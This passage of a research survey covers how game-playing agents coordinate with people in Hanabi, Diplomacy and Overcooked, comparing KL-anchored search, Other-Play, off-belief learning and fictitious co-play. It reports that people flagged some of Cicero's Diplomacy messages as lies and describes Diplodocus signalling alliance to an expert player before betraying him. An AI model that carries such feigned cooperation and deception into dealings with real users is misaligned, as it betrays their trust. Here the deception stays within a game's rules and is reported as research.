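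A one-point improvement means more near the top of the scale than lower down. Hu and colleagues report that training an agent from scratch to an average score of 20 takes about as long as raising that average from 20 to 21. Experienced players also care about perfect games, which are often much harder to achieve than a score of 23 or 24 with the same deck.

Even if piKL3 is better, the experiment doesn't show that the penalty is the reason. piKL3 differs from BR-BC in its practice partner, the penalty during training and the search during play, and any of these could have produced the extra point. Comparing two best responses to piKL-IL, one trained with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0, would isolate the effect of the training penalty. Hu and colleagues didn't have the budget to test the components separately with people.

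Other researchers couldn't easily do it, because the human data and simulated players from this work were not public, as Dizdarević and colleagues point out. Their public challenge, covered in a later section, tests agents with simulated humans.

### Why expert pairs did better

Testers who called themselves experts averaged 23.14 points with a human expert they couldn't identify or talk to, but only 19.29 with piKL3. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts are more predictable than other players and use a few well-known sets of conventions, which they learn from forums and discussion channels. The agents had little chance to learn these conventions because experts tend to play on sites other than BoardGameArena.

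Later measurements on hanab.live, a site where such players meet, support this explanation. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how likely each card was to fail given only the cards the player could see and the literal content of the hints, then subtracted the rate at which the cards actually failed. If a partner's choice of hints conveys nothing beyond their literal content, the difference should average zero over many games. In 425 games between people, it was 26.2 percentage points.

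The cards the players chose failed 5.3% of the time, while the cards that looked safest by the literal odds would have failed 15.6% of the time on the same turns. This gap indicates that hints carried more than their literal meaning. It doesn't prove that two players share a convention, because a partner who just hints at playable cards also produces a large gap.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) looked for situations where people did better than agents. It compared the same 425 games with five levels of agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that uses no human data. The first level learns to take hints literally, and each later level infers more from them. People did better mainly on hints that point to a card other than the ones they touch.

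For example, one player might hint at their partner's red 2 before anyone has played the red 1. If both players take a hint to mean that the card can be played soon, the partner may conclude that they also hold the red 1. They may then play their newest card, assuming it is the red 1, even though no hint has pointed to it.

About 4% of the plays on hanab.live followed an indirect hint. When the hint named a colour, the cards failed 61 percentage points less often than their literal odds predicted. For the most advanced agents, the figures were about 0.5% and 14 points. BR-BC and piKL3 were not included in this comparison, and they might have learned some indirect hints from BoardGameArena. But piKL3's first step could not add conventions that were missing from the BoardGameArena games. Lowering λ makes a simulated player stronger at the conventions in the BC policy, and experts may have been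 using other conventions.

Expert conventions can also explain why beginners scored 5 to 6 points less with experts than with the agents. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of mismatched conventions from a smaller version of Hanabi with a single life. Many human players follow the "Good Touch" principle, under which every card a hint touches will eventually be played. The language model Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" for a playable red 1, but the hint also touched a yellow 1 that the team no longer needed. Its partner, GPT 5.2, assumed that both cards were playable and started with the older one, the useless yellow 1. An expert who assumes that a beginner follows Good Touch can make the same mistake.

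### Other Hanabi agents with human partners

A much simpler agent, trained as a best response to a human model, had already worked well with strangers. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes this agent, Cyclone, which won an internal challenge at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Cyclone scores each possible move on 12 factors, such as the chance that a card is playable. Kantack first adjusted the weights on these factors to match 376 of his own decisions, then trained a second set of weights to score well when playing with this imitation of himself.

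Cyclone averaged 16.5 points with 21 people it had never played with, about four more than an off-belief learning agent then considered the best for human partners. It had no penalty for departing from human play, but its 12 hand-chosen factors left little room for strange habits. Its weights also show how a best response differs from an imitation. Cyclone put half as much weight as the human imitation on playing a card that a hint had singled out, because people sometimes single out cards that aren't playable. It also discarded more often, so its partner had to discard less.

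People read intentions into an agent's hints even when the agent has none. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed 2,040 games from Eger and colleagues' 2017 experiment with three hand-written agents. Two of them, Full and Intentional, chose hints to prompt a particular action from the person. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without any such plan. With all three agents, people played cards that had a 38% to 41% chance of failing by the literal odds. But the cards actually failed 34.4% of the time with Outer, compared with 14.4% with the best of the others. Two participants made more than half of the human plays, but the failure rate was also higher with Outer when the researchers compared the same person's games with different agents.

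Players' opinions are another way to judge a partner. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play two games with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent derived from human play, and a reinforcement learning agent trained only with the rule-based one. The students learned whether their partner was human after the games but before rating it. The researchers expected the person to get the highest ratings and the reinforcement learning agent the lowest, since an agent that trains with a single partner often plays badly with others. They report that their questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones as expected.

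*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) is the closest later test of piKL3's second step. It adds the same λ · ln π term to Q-learning, but π comes from a language model instead of recorded games. The researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to play the cards whose colour the partner had just named or, for a second agent, the cards whose rank the partner had named. They then asked it whether each possible move was a good response to the partner's last action, and turned its yes or no answers into the anchor policy.

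Both agents learned to favour the kind of hint in their instructions, and agents from separate training runs averaged about 23.8 points when they played together. Ten people then played three games each, in random order.

| Partner | Average score | Games that ended with all lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained without the extra term | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden from the person | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 |
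| Instructed agent, instruction shown to the person | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 |

The first two scores are too close to tell apart with ten games each, but showing people the instruction improved scores by a large amount. The penalty had led the agents to conventions that experienced players commonly use, but people's scores clearly improved only when they knew which one their partner was following. A penalty towards a plausible convention may therefore help little by itself if people can't tell which convention the agent has learned.

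## The penalty in Diplomacy, where cooperation and competition mix

Hanabi players share one score, so a partner who understands a hint has good reason to act on it. In no-press Diplomacy, an agent has to coordinate with people who are also its rivals. Players can communicate only through their orders, and a neighbour who understands a signal may use it to plan an attack.

Each game year begins with two rounds of movement, in spring and autumn. An army or fleet can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one or support another unit, and fleets can also carry armies across water. In winter, players who have gained supply centres build units, and players who have lost them remove units. If nobody reaches 18 centres, a common scoring system divides the points in proportion to the square of each player's centre count. Five survivors with 10, 8, 7, 5 and 4 centres would get 39%, 25%, 19%, 10%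 and 6%. The shares total 100%, so any gain comes at other players' expense, but two neighbours can both gain by attacking a third.

### Searching one turn ahead

Jacob and colleagues used piKL-hedge to choose an agent's orders one turn at a time. An imitation policy proposes up to 30 sets of orders for each player, and a value network trained on human games estimates each player's final score after any combination of these orders. piKL-hedge then computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, with the imitation policy as the anchor.

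Scores here run from 0 to 1, so a λ of 0.1 is a strong penalty. If one set of orders is worth 0.02 more than another, the search multiplies its relative probability by only 1.2. At λ = 0.001, the factor is nearly 500 million.

Jacob and colleagues tested the agent's predictions on 226 human games. To measure its strength, they played it against six copies of the imitation policy in 700 games at each setting of λ. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did and scored about 20%, 1.4 times the equal share of 14.3%. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by roughly 5% in score and 6% in prediction.

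A weak penalty therefore doesn't seem to have hurt the agent's performance. In a more varied test, which filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents, piKL-hedge with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for a similar agent without the penalty. That gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and all the opponents were bots. Unlike in chess and Go, search didn't clearly predict people better than imitation alone.

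### DiL-piKL: a different λ for each simulated player

A single λ models every player as equally close to the anchor, though some people play by habit and others calculate carefully. For the agent Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single value with a probability distribution, a method they call distributional lambda piKL, or DiL-piKL. On each turn, it works as follows.

1. A policy network proposes up to 30 sets of orders for each player.
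2. Every simulated player draws a λ at random, usually from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability.
3. Each player picks a set of orders using the piKL formula with that λ.
4. The algorithm updates its estimate of what each set of orders earns against the other players' choices, then returns to step 2.
5. After many repetitions, the agent plays the policy it has computed for itself at λ = 0.0001.

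Suppose Italy can attack Austria or leave it alone. People in Italy's position attack 80% of the time, but leaving Austria alone is worth two percentage points more. If these values stay fixed, the formula gives the following probabilities.

| Italy's λ | Probability that Italy attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% |
| 0.01 | 35% |
| 0.001 | Practically zero |
| 0.0001 | Practically zero |
| Average over the four | 28% |

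An agent playing Austria that assumed a λ of 0.001 would have no reason to guard the border, but with DiL-piKL it prepares for an attack that happens more than a quarter of the time.

The agent uses the lowest λ for its own move because imitating human-like players is usually not the best reply to them. The simulated opponents still play as if it drew its λ like everyone else, since real opponents wouldn't know how closely it follows human play. On the first turn, however, the agent uses larger values for everyone, including 0.01 for itself, so that its openings are more varied and more like people's.

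Extreme penalty weights for the agent and the other players turn this method into imitation, a best response to imitation, or an equilibrium of the original game. Of these, Diplodocus is closest to a best response, but the players it responds to range from near-imitators to strong planners.

Bakhtin and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, DiL-piKL converges to the only equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. The result doesn't cover seven-player Diplomacy. Games with cooperation can have several such equilibria, as the A/B game did when λ was small.

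### Adding self-play

Search also needs good estimates of a position's value, but a value network trained on human games learns from play that contains many blunders. In Diplomacy, a few well-placed units can form a stalemate line that no attacker can break if the defender gives the right orders. A network trained on such error-prone play will undervalue that position.

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore built a self-play algorithm, RL-DiL-piKL, around the search. It starts with policy and value networks trained on about 46,000 online games, using only the orders of players in the top half of the ratings. The agent then plays all seven powers and runs DiL-piKL on every turn. The search results become training targets for both networks, much as in DORA, an earlier agent that learned without human data. Each simulated player's orders come from a policy with a randomly chosen λ, so the training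 data include both human-like play and stronger play. The anchor policy and the distribution of λ stay fixed throughout training.

The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-High with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. Self-play was essential. When the researchers added DiL-piKL to networks trained only by imitation, it scored little better than search without a penalty.

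### Starting from imitation, with and without a penalty

The same experiments compared Diplodocus with agents that used human data in other ways. DNVI started from the imitation networks and trained through self-play with no penalty. DNVI-NPU did the same, but its candidate orders during self-play still came from the original imitation policy. BRBot, the Diplomacy version of BR-BC, trained as a best response to six copies of the imitation policy.

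Each agent played 1,000 games, with seats randomly assigned to it and a fixed population of eight other bots. The standard error of each score is about one percentage point.

| Agent | Use of human data in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Starting point and penalty | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Starting point and penalty | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point and source of candidate orders | 20% |
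| BRBot | Starting point and simulated opponents | 18% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% |
| DORA | None | 13% |

Starting from human-like play helped little on its own, since DNVI scored only two points more than DORA. Both agents also became worse at predicting human orders during training, but Diplodocus-High kept most of its accuracy at this while its score against six human-like bots rose.

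The choice of opponents may have widened Diplodocus's lead. Five of the eight bots in the population used DiL-piKL themselves, so they behaved much as Diplodocus predicted. DNVI also used a different search algorithm in training, so the penalty wasn't its only difference from Diplodocus.

### Two hundred games with people

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people. BRBot, DORA and the two versions of Diplodocus played 50 games each. The human players knew that one opponent was a bot but not which, and they were paid by the hour so that they had less reason to collude. The organizers used Elo ratings to rank the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games. These ratings adjust for the strength of the opposition and for the starting country, since some countries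 are easier to play.

| Participant | Elo rank | Elo rating | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Human data clearly helped, as Diplodocus-High scored 14 points more than DORA, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. It is unclear whether the penalty improves on a plain best response, because Diplodocus-High led BRBot by four points, less than the standard error, and the Hanabi comparison between piKL3 and BR-BC was similarly inconclusive. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that the results don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best people. Two people had higher averages, but one played two games and the other only one.

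DNVI didn't take part, so the only evidence that a penalty works better than a human-like start comes from games between bots. The contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, which affected all the agents.

### Cicero and negotiation

In full Diplomacy, players exchange private messages before they write their orders. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to this version with an agent called Cicero. Its anchor policy takes the conversation as input, so a promise changes what Cicero predicts a player will do. The search then adjusts that prediction according to what would benefit the player.

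In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and pulls back too. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its defences in place. If England agrees but asks Cicero to vacate two valuable provinces, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because the full deal would leave it too exposed.

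Cicero chooses its own orders by the same kind of rule as piKL3, maximizing expected score plus λ · ln τ, with λ set to 0.003. To be chosen, orders that people are ten times less likely to give must therefore have an expected score about 0.7 percentage points higher. A language model trained on human games turns the planned moves into messages, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's position.

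Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 opponents who weren't told that they were playing with an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. Much of that difference is arithmetic, because a player who takes 25.8% leaves an average of 12.4% for each of the other six. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero is no longer the strongest agent at choosing moves. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a general-purpose language model to reproduce the policies that piKL-hedge computes. In no-press games among bots, with no search during play, its average score was 23.0%, compared with Cicero's 20.8%. These tests included no human players, so its advantage may not carry over to games with people.

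Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, asked how much of Cicero's success came from communication. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20, but it had 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good.

To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's intended orders before negotiation began. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the player hadn't planned the move but then made it. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. People also marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet an automated check found that Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did, although only about half the broken commitments it flagged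 were real.

Part of this gap may reflect distrust of machines. Unlike the league players, these participants knew that bots were present, and they became good at identifying them. They deliberately lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to people. Cicero might have been more persuasive if they had thought it was human.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Copies using the best form of communication gained 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random messages from old games, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 more centres. This suggests that tactics account for most of Cicero's strength, although copies of one agent may need to communicate less than players who don't know each other.

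Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, found that in human games, players who discussed moves more tended to gain more centres that year, with a correlation of 0.24. Winners also negotiated more than losers with the same number of centres. It is uncertain whether negotiating more leads to success, since a player with reliable allies also has more to discuss.

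### Good coordination or good competition?

A high score in Diplomacy can come from helping an ally, outmanoeuvring an enemy or betraying a friend at the right moment. DORA's poor results with people show that tactical skill isn't enough, but they don't show that it failed for lack of cooperation, because an agent also needs to predict what its enemies will do. One expert who reviewed DORA's games noticed that when it played Turkey, it repeatedly acted as if Russia would not attack.

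Bakhtin and colleagues asked three experts to judge seven tournament games by each agent without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed much more about how well the agents cooperated.

| Agent | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Low | Very strong in one game, self-defeating in others | Good |
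| Diplodocus-Low | Pretty good | Poor | Good |
| BRBot | Able to cooperate, but signals too much | Poor | Poor |
| DORA | Makes an effort, but misjudges people | Poor | Middling to poor |

Each expert saw different games, which may explain some of the disagreement. Expert 1 liked having Diplodocus-Low as an ally partly because its changes of alliance seemed predictable enough to exploit, but complained that it reconsidered its alliances every turn, sometimes before it could benefit from its earlier signals.

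Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes such a change in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). In a no-press game, he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres, which players often treat as an act of war. It then built fleets, which are little threat to Austria, and repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need it. Zijlstra took this as an offer of alliance, began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

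The agent had used signals that an experienced person understood, which agents trained only with themselves usually fail to do. It may not have planned the betrayal from the start, because it recalculates its orders every turn. But its partner's losses probably raised its own score, whereas in Hanabi or Overcooked they would have lowered it. A high average score in Diplomacy is therefore weaker evidence that an agent is a good partner than a high average score in a common-payoff game.

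## Coordinating without human data, and how much data an anchor needs

piKL3 learned from about 240,000 human games and Diplodocus from about 46,000. Most tasks have no such records, and collecting them is expensive and can raise privacy concerns. Some researchers therefore take a different view: a person is just one kind of unfamiliar partner, so an agent that copes with a wide enough range of partners will also cope with people.

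There is a good case for training without human data. Self-play agents fail largely because they have trained with only one partner, and human data isn't the only remedy. A human model trained on a few games can be so poor that it teaches the agent to expect the wrong behaviour, as happened in two of the Overcooked layouts. Even a good model mostly describes typical players, while the next partner may be a beginner or an expert. Strangers also often coordinate without shared conventions. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) points out that people who meet for the first time can still communicate by sharing plain facts, and that they usually reason only a few steps deep about what others are thinking.

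Supporters of the two approaches agree that if an agent could accurately predict what people will do, coordinating with them would reduce to learning a best response, as Hu and colleagues write in the paper on Other-Play. The two sides disagree about how often such predictions are available and how well an agent can do without them.

### Other-Play: no arbitrary choices

Other-Play targets the arbitrary choices that make one self-play run incompatible with another. It needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave it unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. Self-play maximizes J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximizes

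the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels rearranged.

Each copy of the agent sees the colours under its own random relabelling, which changes from game to game, so one player's red may be the other's green. Suppose the copies start to develop a code in which "red" means "play your newest card". When one gives this hint, the other sees that colour as red only one time in five. The code therefore usually fails, and training favours habits that don't depend on the names of the colours.

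Relabelling both players in the same way does not change the score, so relabelling one player at random gives the same average score as relabelling each independently. Two independently relabelled players behave like agents from separate training runs that made their arbitrary choices at random. Other-Play therefore trains a single agent on a kind of cross-play score.

Hu and colleagues prove that if two designers must choose training methods without consulting each other, and one uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than use it too. The proof assumes that nothing outside the game's rules distinguishes the symmetric options. This assumption doesn't hold for people, but in preliminary tests Other-Play agents still scored higher with people than self-play agents did.

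The A/B game shows how this assumption can hurt performance with people. Swapping A and B leaves the game unchanged, so Other-Play pairs an agent that always chooses A with a partner that chooses B half the time, and they average 5 points. Every other policy also averages 5, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. But people may still favor one letter, and if they choose A nine times in ten, always choosing A averages 9 points with them.

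Some conventions also remain after the relabelling. Hanabi players could use colour hints for cards to play and rank hints for cards to keep, or the reverse. Colours and ranks aren't interchangeable, so no symmetry maps one convention to the other, and separate training runs could settle on different ones.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a smaller example. Two players each choose a lever, see what the other chose, and then choose again. They lose a point whenever they fail to match. If they matched the first time, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Each plan is optimal under Other-Play, but a player who repeats will fail to match one who switches. Most people would presumably repeat, but the Other-Play objective does not favour that plan.

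Finding the symmetries can also be computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They propose a method that doesn't need them. One agent learns a best response to an uninformed player, the next learns a best response to that agent, and so on, with all levels training at the same time. In Hanabi, the results were competitive with other methods, including when the agents were paired with a bot built to play like a person.

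### Off-Belief Learning: taking hints literally

Off-Belief Learning limits what an agent infers from its partner's moves. Suppose a game of Hanabi has just begun, a player can see no green cards, and their partner points out one green card in the player's hand. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so the literal hint leaves a 30% chance that the card is playable. If the pair has agreed to name colours only for playable cards, the chance is 100%. Self-play agents develop agreements like this, which a new partner won't know.

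The method starts with a fixed policy π₀, often one that acts at random. The new policy, π₁, chooses each action assuming that everyone has followed π₀ so far and will follow π₁ from now on. A random player would have been just as likely to hint "green" if the card had been unplayable, so π₁ infers from the hint only that the card is green.

The assumption about future moves also matters, because an ordinary best response to a random player would gain little from giving hints if the partner's future moves were random too. Off-Belief Learning instead assumes that the partner will make good use of facts. The agent can therefore learn to hint "1" at the start of a game, when every 1 is playable and the partner needs no convention to work that out.

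For a player who has seen the history h, the value of an action a is

Q(a | h) = Σ P(s | h, π₀) · [r(s, a) + V₁(s, a)]

The sum runs over every full situation s that fits the history, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and V₁(s, a) is the average return afterwards if everyone follows π₁. The policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a small number. This has the same form as the anchored policy derived earlier, with a uniform anchor and T in place of λ.

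These equations have only one solution. On the last move of the game there is no later play, so π₀ determines the value of every action, and these values determine π₁. The values on the move before then follow, and so on back to the first move. Hu and colleagues prove that separate training runs with the same π₀ and T should arrive at the same policy, whatever their random seeds. Ordinary self-play doesn't have this guarantee, because the meaning of a hint depends on the partner's policy, which is still changing.

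Starting from a random π₀, the agent averaged 20.92 points in Hanabi when paired with a copy of itself. The self-play agents described earlier averaged about 24, so their conventions added roughly three points.

Repeating the procedure adds inferences one step at a time. The level 2 agent uses level 1 as its π₀, so it assumes its partner has been trying to share useful facts. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers the partner can see a problem with it. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. Hu and colleagues report that level 1 cooperated better with an imitation of human players than any earlier method, and that higher levels did even better.

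The results with real people are less favourable. Kantack's agent Cyclone did better with strangers than an Off-Belief Learning agent did, and even the most advanced level of Off-Belief Learning seldom acts on experienced players' indirect hints.

### Fictitious co-play: partners of many skills

Fictitious co-play trains an agent to adapt to its partner during the game. Strouse and colleagues trained the agent with saved self-play agents that differed in skill and could follow different conventions. These partners never changed, so the agent had to do all the adapting. Its network had a memory, which let it use what it had seen its partner do earlier in the game.

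The value of adapting depends on how long the partners play together. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the A/B game with a partner who makes the same choice every time. An agent that trained with equal numbers of A and B partners has to guess in the first round, which earns 5 points on average. It can then copy its partner and earn 10 in each later round, for a total of 95 out of 100. If nine people in ten always choose A and the tenth always chooses B, an agent that always chooses A averages only 90, while one that starts with A and then copies its partner averages 99. Knowing people's habits therefore gains an adaptive agent four points, which is a large share of the 10 available in a single round but a small share of the 100 available in ten.

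Variety in the training partners' skill made the greatest difference in Overcooked. When an agent trained with partners of varied skill was paired with untrained partners that moved at random, the team delivered 8.6 soups per game. This fell to 1.0 if the agent had trained only with fully trained partners, and to 3.2 if those partners also had different network designs. The number of training runs used to produce the partners mattered less. With the human proxy, the agent's team delivered 8.4 soups when its training partners came from four runs, 10.6 with 32 runs, and 10.8 with 128.

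In the human study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and earned $0.10 per soup. The average bonus was $6.74, which implies about 3.4 soups per game. Participants delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with BR-BC (a difference of 7.8 standard errors), and more with BR-BC than with self-play (4.5 standard errors).

People's preferences were less clear-cut. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred. They favoured fictitious co-play over BR-BC, but the difference was only just significant (p = .047). They also preferred BR-BC to an agent from a population that had trained together (p = .003), although the two didn't differ significantly in soups delivered. Human data may therefore make an agent more pleasant to play with even when it doesn't raise the score.

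The recorded games suggest why the fictitious co-play agent did well. In layouts with two pots, it used them almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. It also spent more time moving than the other agents in four of the five layouts, which suggests it got stuck behind people less often. These results support the view that robustness is enough in Overcooked, though BR-BC had very little human data in this comparison.

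Separate training runs may still miss conventions that people use. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduces CoMeDi, which trains each new partner to do badly with the earlier ones so that it finds a different convention. A partner could also do badly with them by deliberately sabotaging games with strangers, so the method includes a safeguard. In an Overcooked study, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner and did better only with the CoMeDi agent (p = .045). The paper attributes this partly to the agent learning several conventions that people use, and partly to it coping better when people depart from them.

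All these partners learn to maximize the game's score, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Every partner in a fictitious co-play population learns to make onion soup, so if a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, an agent trained with that population spoils it. The paper proposes training with partners that have a range of preferences, even ones that lower the score. Someone then has to decide which preferences to include, and records of human play are one way to learn what people prefer.

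### Training in many kitchens

An agent can also train through self-play in a different kitchen each time, as Jha and colleagues' agent did. A habit such as always using the top pot then helps little because the next kitchen may not have a top pot, so the agent has to learn ways of working that suit almost any kitchen.

Some of these are still arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues trained several agents this way and looked at what they did in Coordination Ring when holding an onion in the bottom left corner. Some preferred to go up, starting a clockwise loop, and others right, starting a counterclockwise one, so a newcomer would have to be ready for both.

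Their own method, cross-environment co-play, takes six such agents, each saved at three stages of training, and trains a new agent with all 18 copies in randomly generated kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens, without good results. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent an extra task, predicting what the kitchen would look like one step later. This depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent has to learn to anticipate its partner. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without the extra task.

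The resulting agent adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation, it holds an onion next to a pot containing one onion, and another pot contains two. With a well-trained partner, it tends to use the nearer pot, apparently because the partner is likely to add the last onion. With a less-trained partner, it more often fills the other pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. The researchers could also estimate a human partner's skill from the agent's internal activity, and the estimates loosely matched how much experience people said they had.

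The researchers also tested agents in 100 new kitchens. Agents trained in only one kitchen failed there, including those trained with varied partners. This is a problem for BR-BC too, since human recordings from one kitchen may not show how people would behave in another.

### A leaderboard with little human data

Dizdarević and colleagues compared most of these approaches in Hanabi, where a partner's actions are harder to interpret than in Overcooked. Entrants in their challenge may use only 1,858 recorded two-player games and 1,221 three-player games. The researchers trained their own agents on 1,000 games of each kind and used the rest to choose between training runs. The test partners were simulated players based on a private collection of 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live.

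The table shows average scores from the first leaderboard, published in 2025, with medians in brackets. Most agents played 1,000 games in each version.

| Agent | Human games used in training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 (22) | Not tested |
| BR-BC | 1,000 | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
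| Other-Play | None | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| HDR-IPPO | 1,000 | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1, with written conventions | None | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| BC | 1,000 | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| BR-BC, outside the data limit | Full collection | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |

In the two-player game, Off-Belief Learning outscored BR-BC by 1.6 points when BR-BC had 1,000 human games. With the full collection, BR-BC scored higher by about the same margin. The better approach therefore depends on the amount of data. However, BR-BC had an advantage in the second comparison because its practice partner and the test partners learned from the same games.

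HDR-IPPO, the method that combines a BC starting policy with a KL penalty, did poorly with so little data. Its anchor predicted only 46% of human moves, compared with 67% for BC policies trained on the full collection. The penalty kept the agent close to this anchor, which averaged 2.12 points. With similar penalty weights and the full collection, the same method produced two-player agents that averaged 22.76 points when playing with copies of themselves. This suggests that the main problem was the poor anchor rather than the method.

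BR-BC used an equally limited human model but scored 6.7 points more than HDR-IPPO in the two-player game. It predicted only 25% of human moves correctly, compared with HDR-IPPO's 40%, so an agent can be a better partner while being less human-like. BR-BC has to respond to the human model's mistakes but, unlike HDR-IPPO, isn't penalized for failing to copy them.

With three players, the order changes to DeepSeek-R1, HDR-IPPO, Other-Play, BR-BC and fictitious co-play. Off-Belief Learning is missing only because the researchers had no trained three-player version. BR-BC may have dropped because it made only a third of the moves in training, while two weak BC partners made the rest. Some of the three-player tests also put two copies of the same agent in one team. HDR-IPPO had trained with copies of itself, but BR-BC had finished its training with only BC partners.

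Other differences between the agents make the rankings hard to interpret. BC, HDR-IPPO and fictitious co-play used networks with memory, while BR-BC, Other-Play and self-play did not. Memory can't explain why BR-BC beat HDR-IPPO with two players, since only HDR-IPPO had it. Off-Belief Learning used an agent that its developers had already trained and tuned. The self-play and fictitious co-play agents each had only one training run, so chance may have affected their scores. All the partners were simulated, and the ranking could be different with real people.

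Fictitious co-play did much worse in Hanabi than in Overcooked, although it trained with 144 partners from 36 runs. Hanabi has far more possible conventions, so few of the training partners may have resembled human ones. An agent that misunderstands its partner can also lose a life before it has a chance to adapt.

The DeepSeek-R1 results are a poor guide to current language models. The model dates from January 2025, played only 100 games in each version and had no special training for Hanabi. The published prompt also swaps the numbers of hint tokens and lives, giving the team three hint tokens and eight lives, though its rule that the game ends when three lives are gone is correct. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* includes newer models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, but its version of Hanabi has one life and three hint tokens, and the models play with one another, so its scores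 can't be compared with those on the leaderboard.

### An instruction in place of recorded games

DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.5 points more in the two-player game when its prompt described the conventions of hanab.live players. Written conventions can also provide an anchor for reinforcement learning. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* does this with instructRL, which uses a language model to identify actions that fit an instruction and favours them during training.

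The paper first tests the idea in a small game. Alice can see whether each of five balls is worth 1 point or −1, but Bob can't. Alice says a number, and Bob either takes a ball or ends the game. Each ball he takes goes back on the table with a value of −1. The natural code is for Bob to take the ball Alice names and to end the game when she repeats a number. But many other codes work equally well, and ordinary training produced different ones in different runs.

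The researchers gave a small language model, GPT-J, the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner" and used its predictions as Bob's anchor. All ten training runs then arrived at the natural plan. The instruction doesn't mention when to stop, and GPT-J couldn't infer it, but Bob learned it from the game's rewards. The anchor only had to select a convention.

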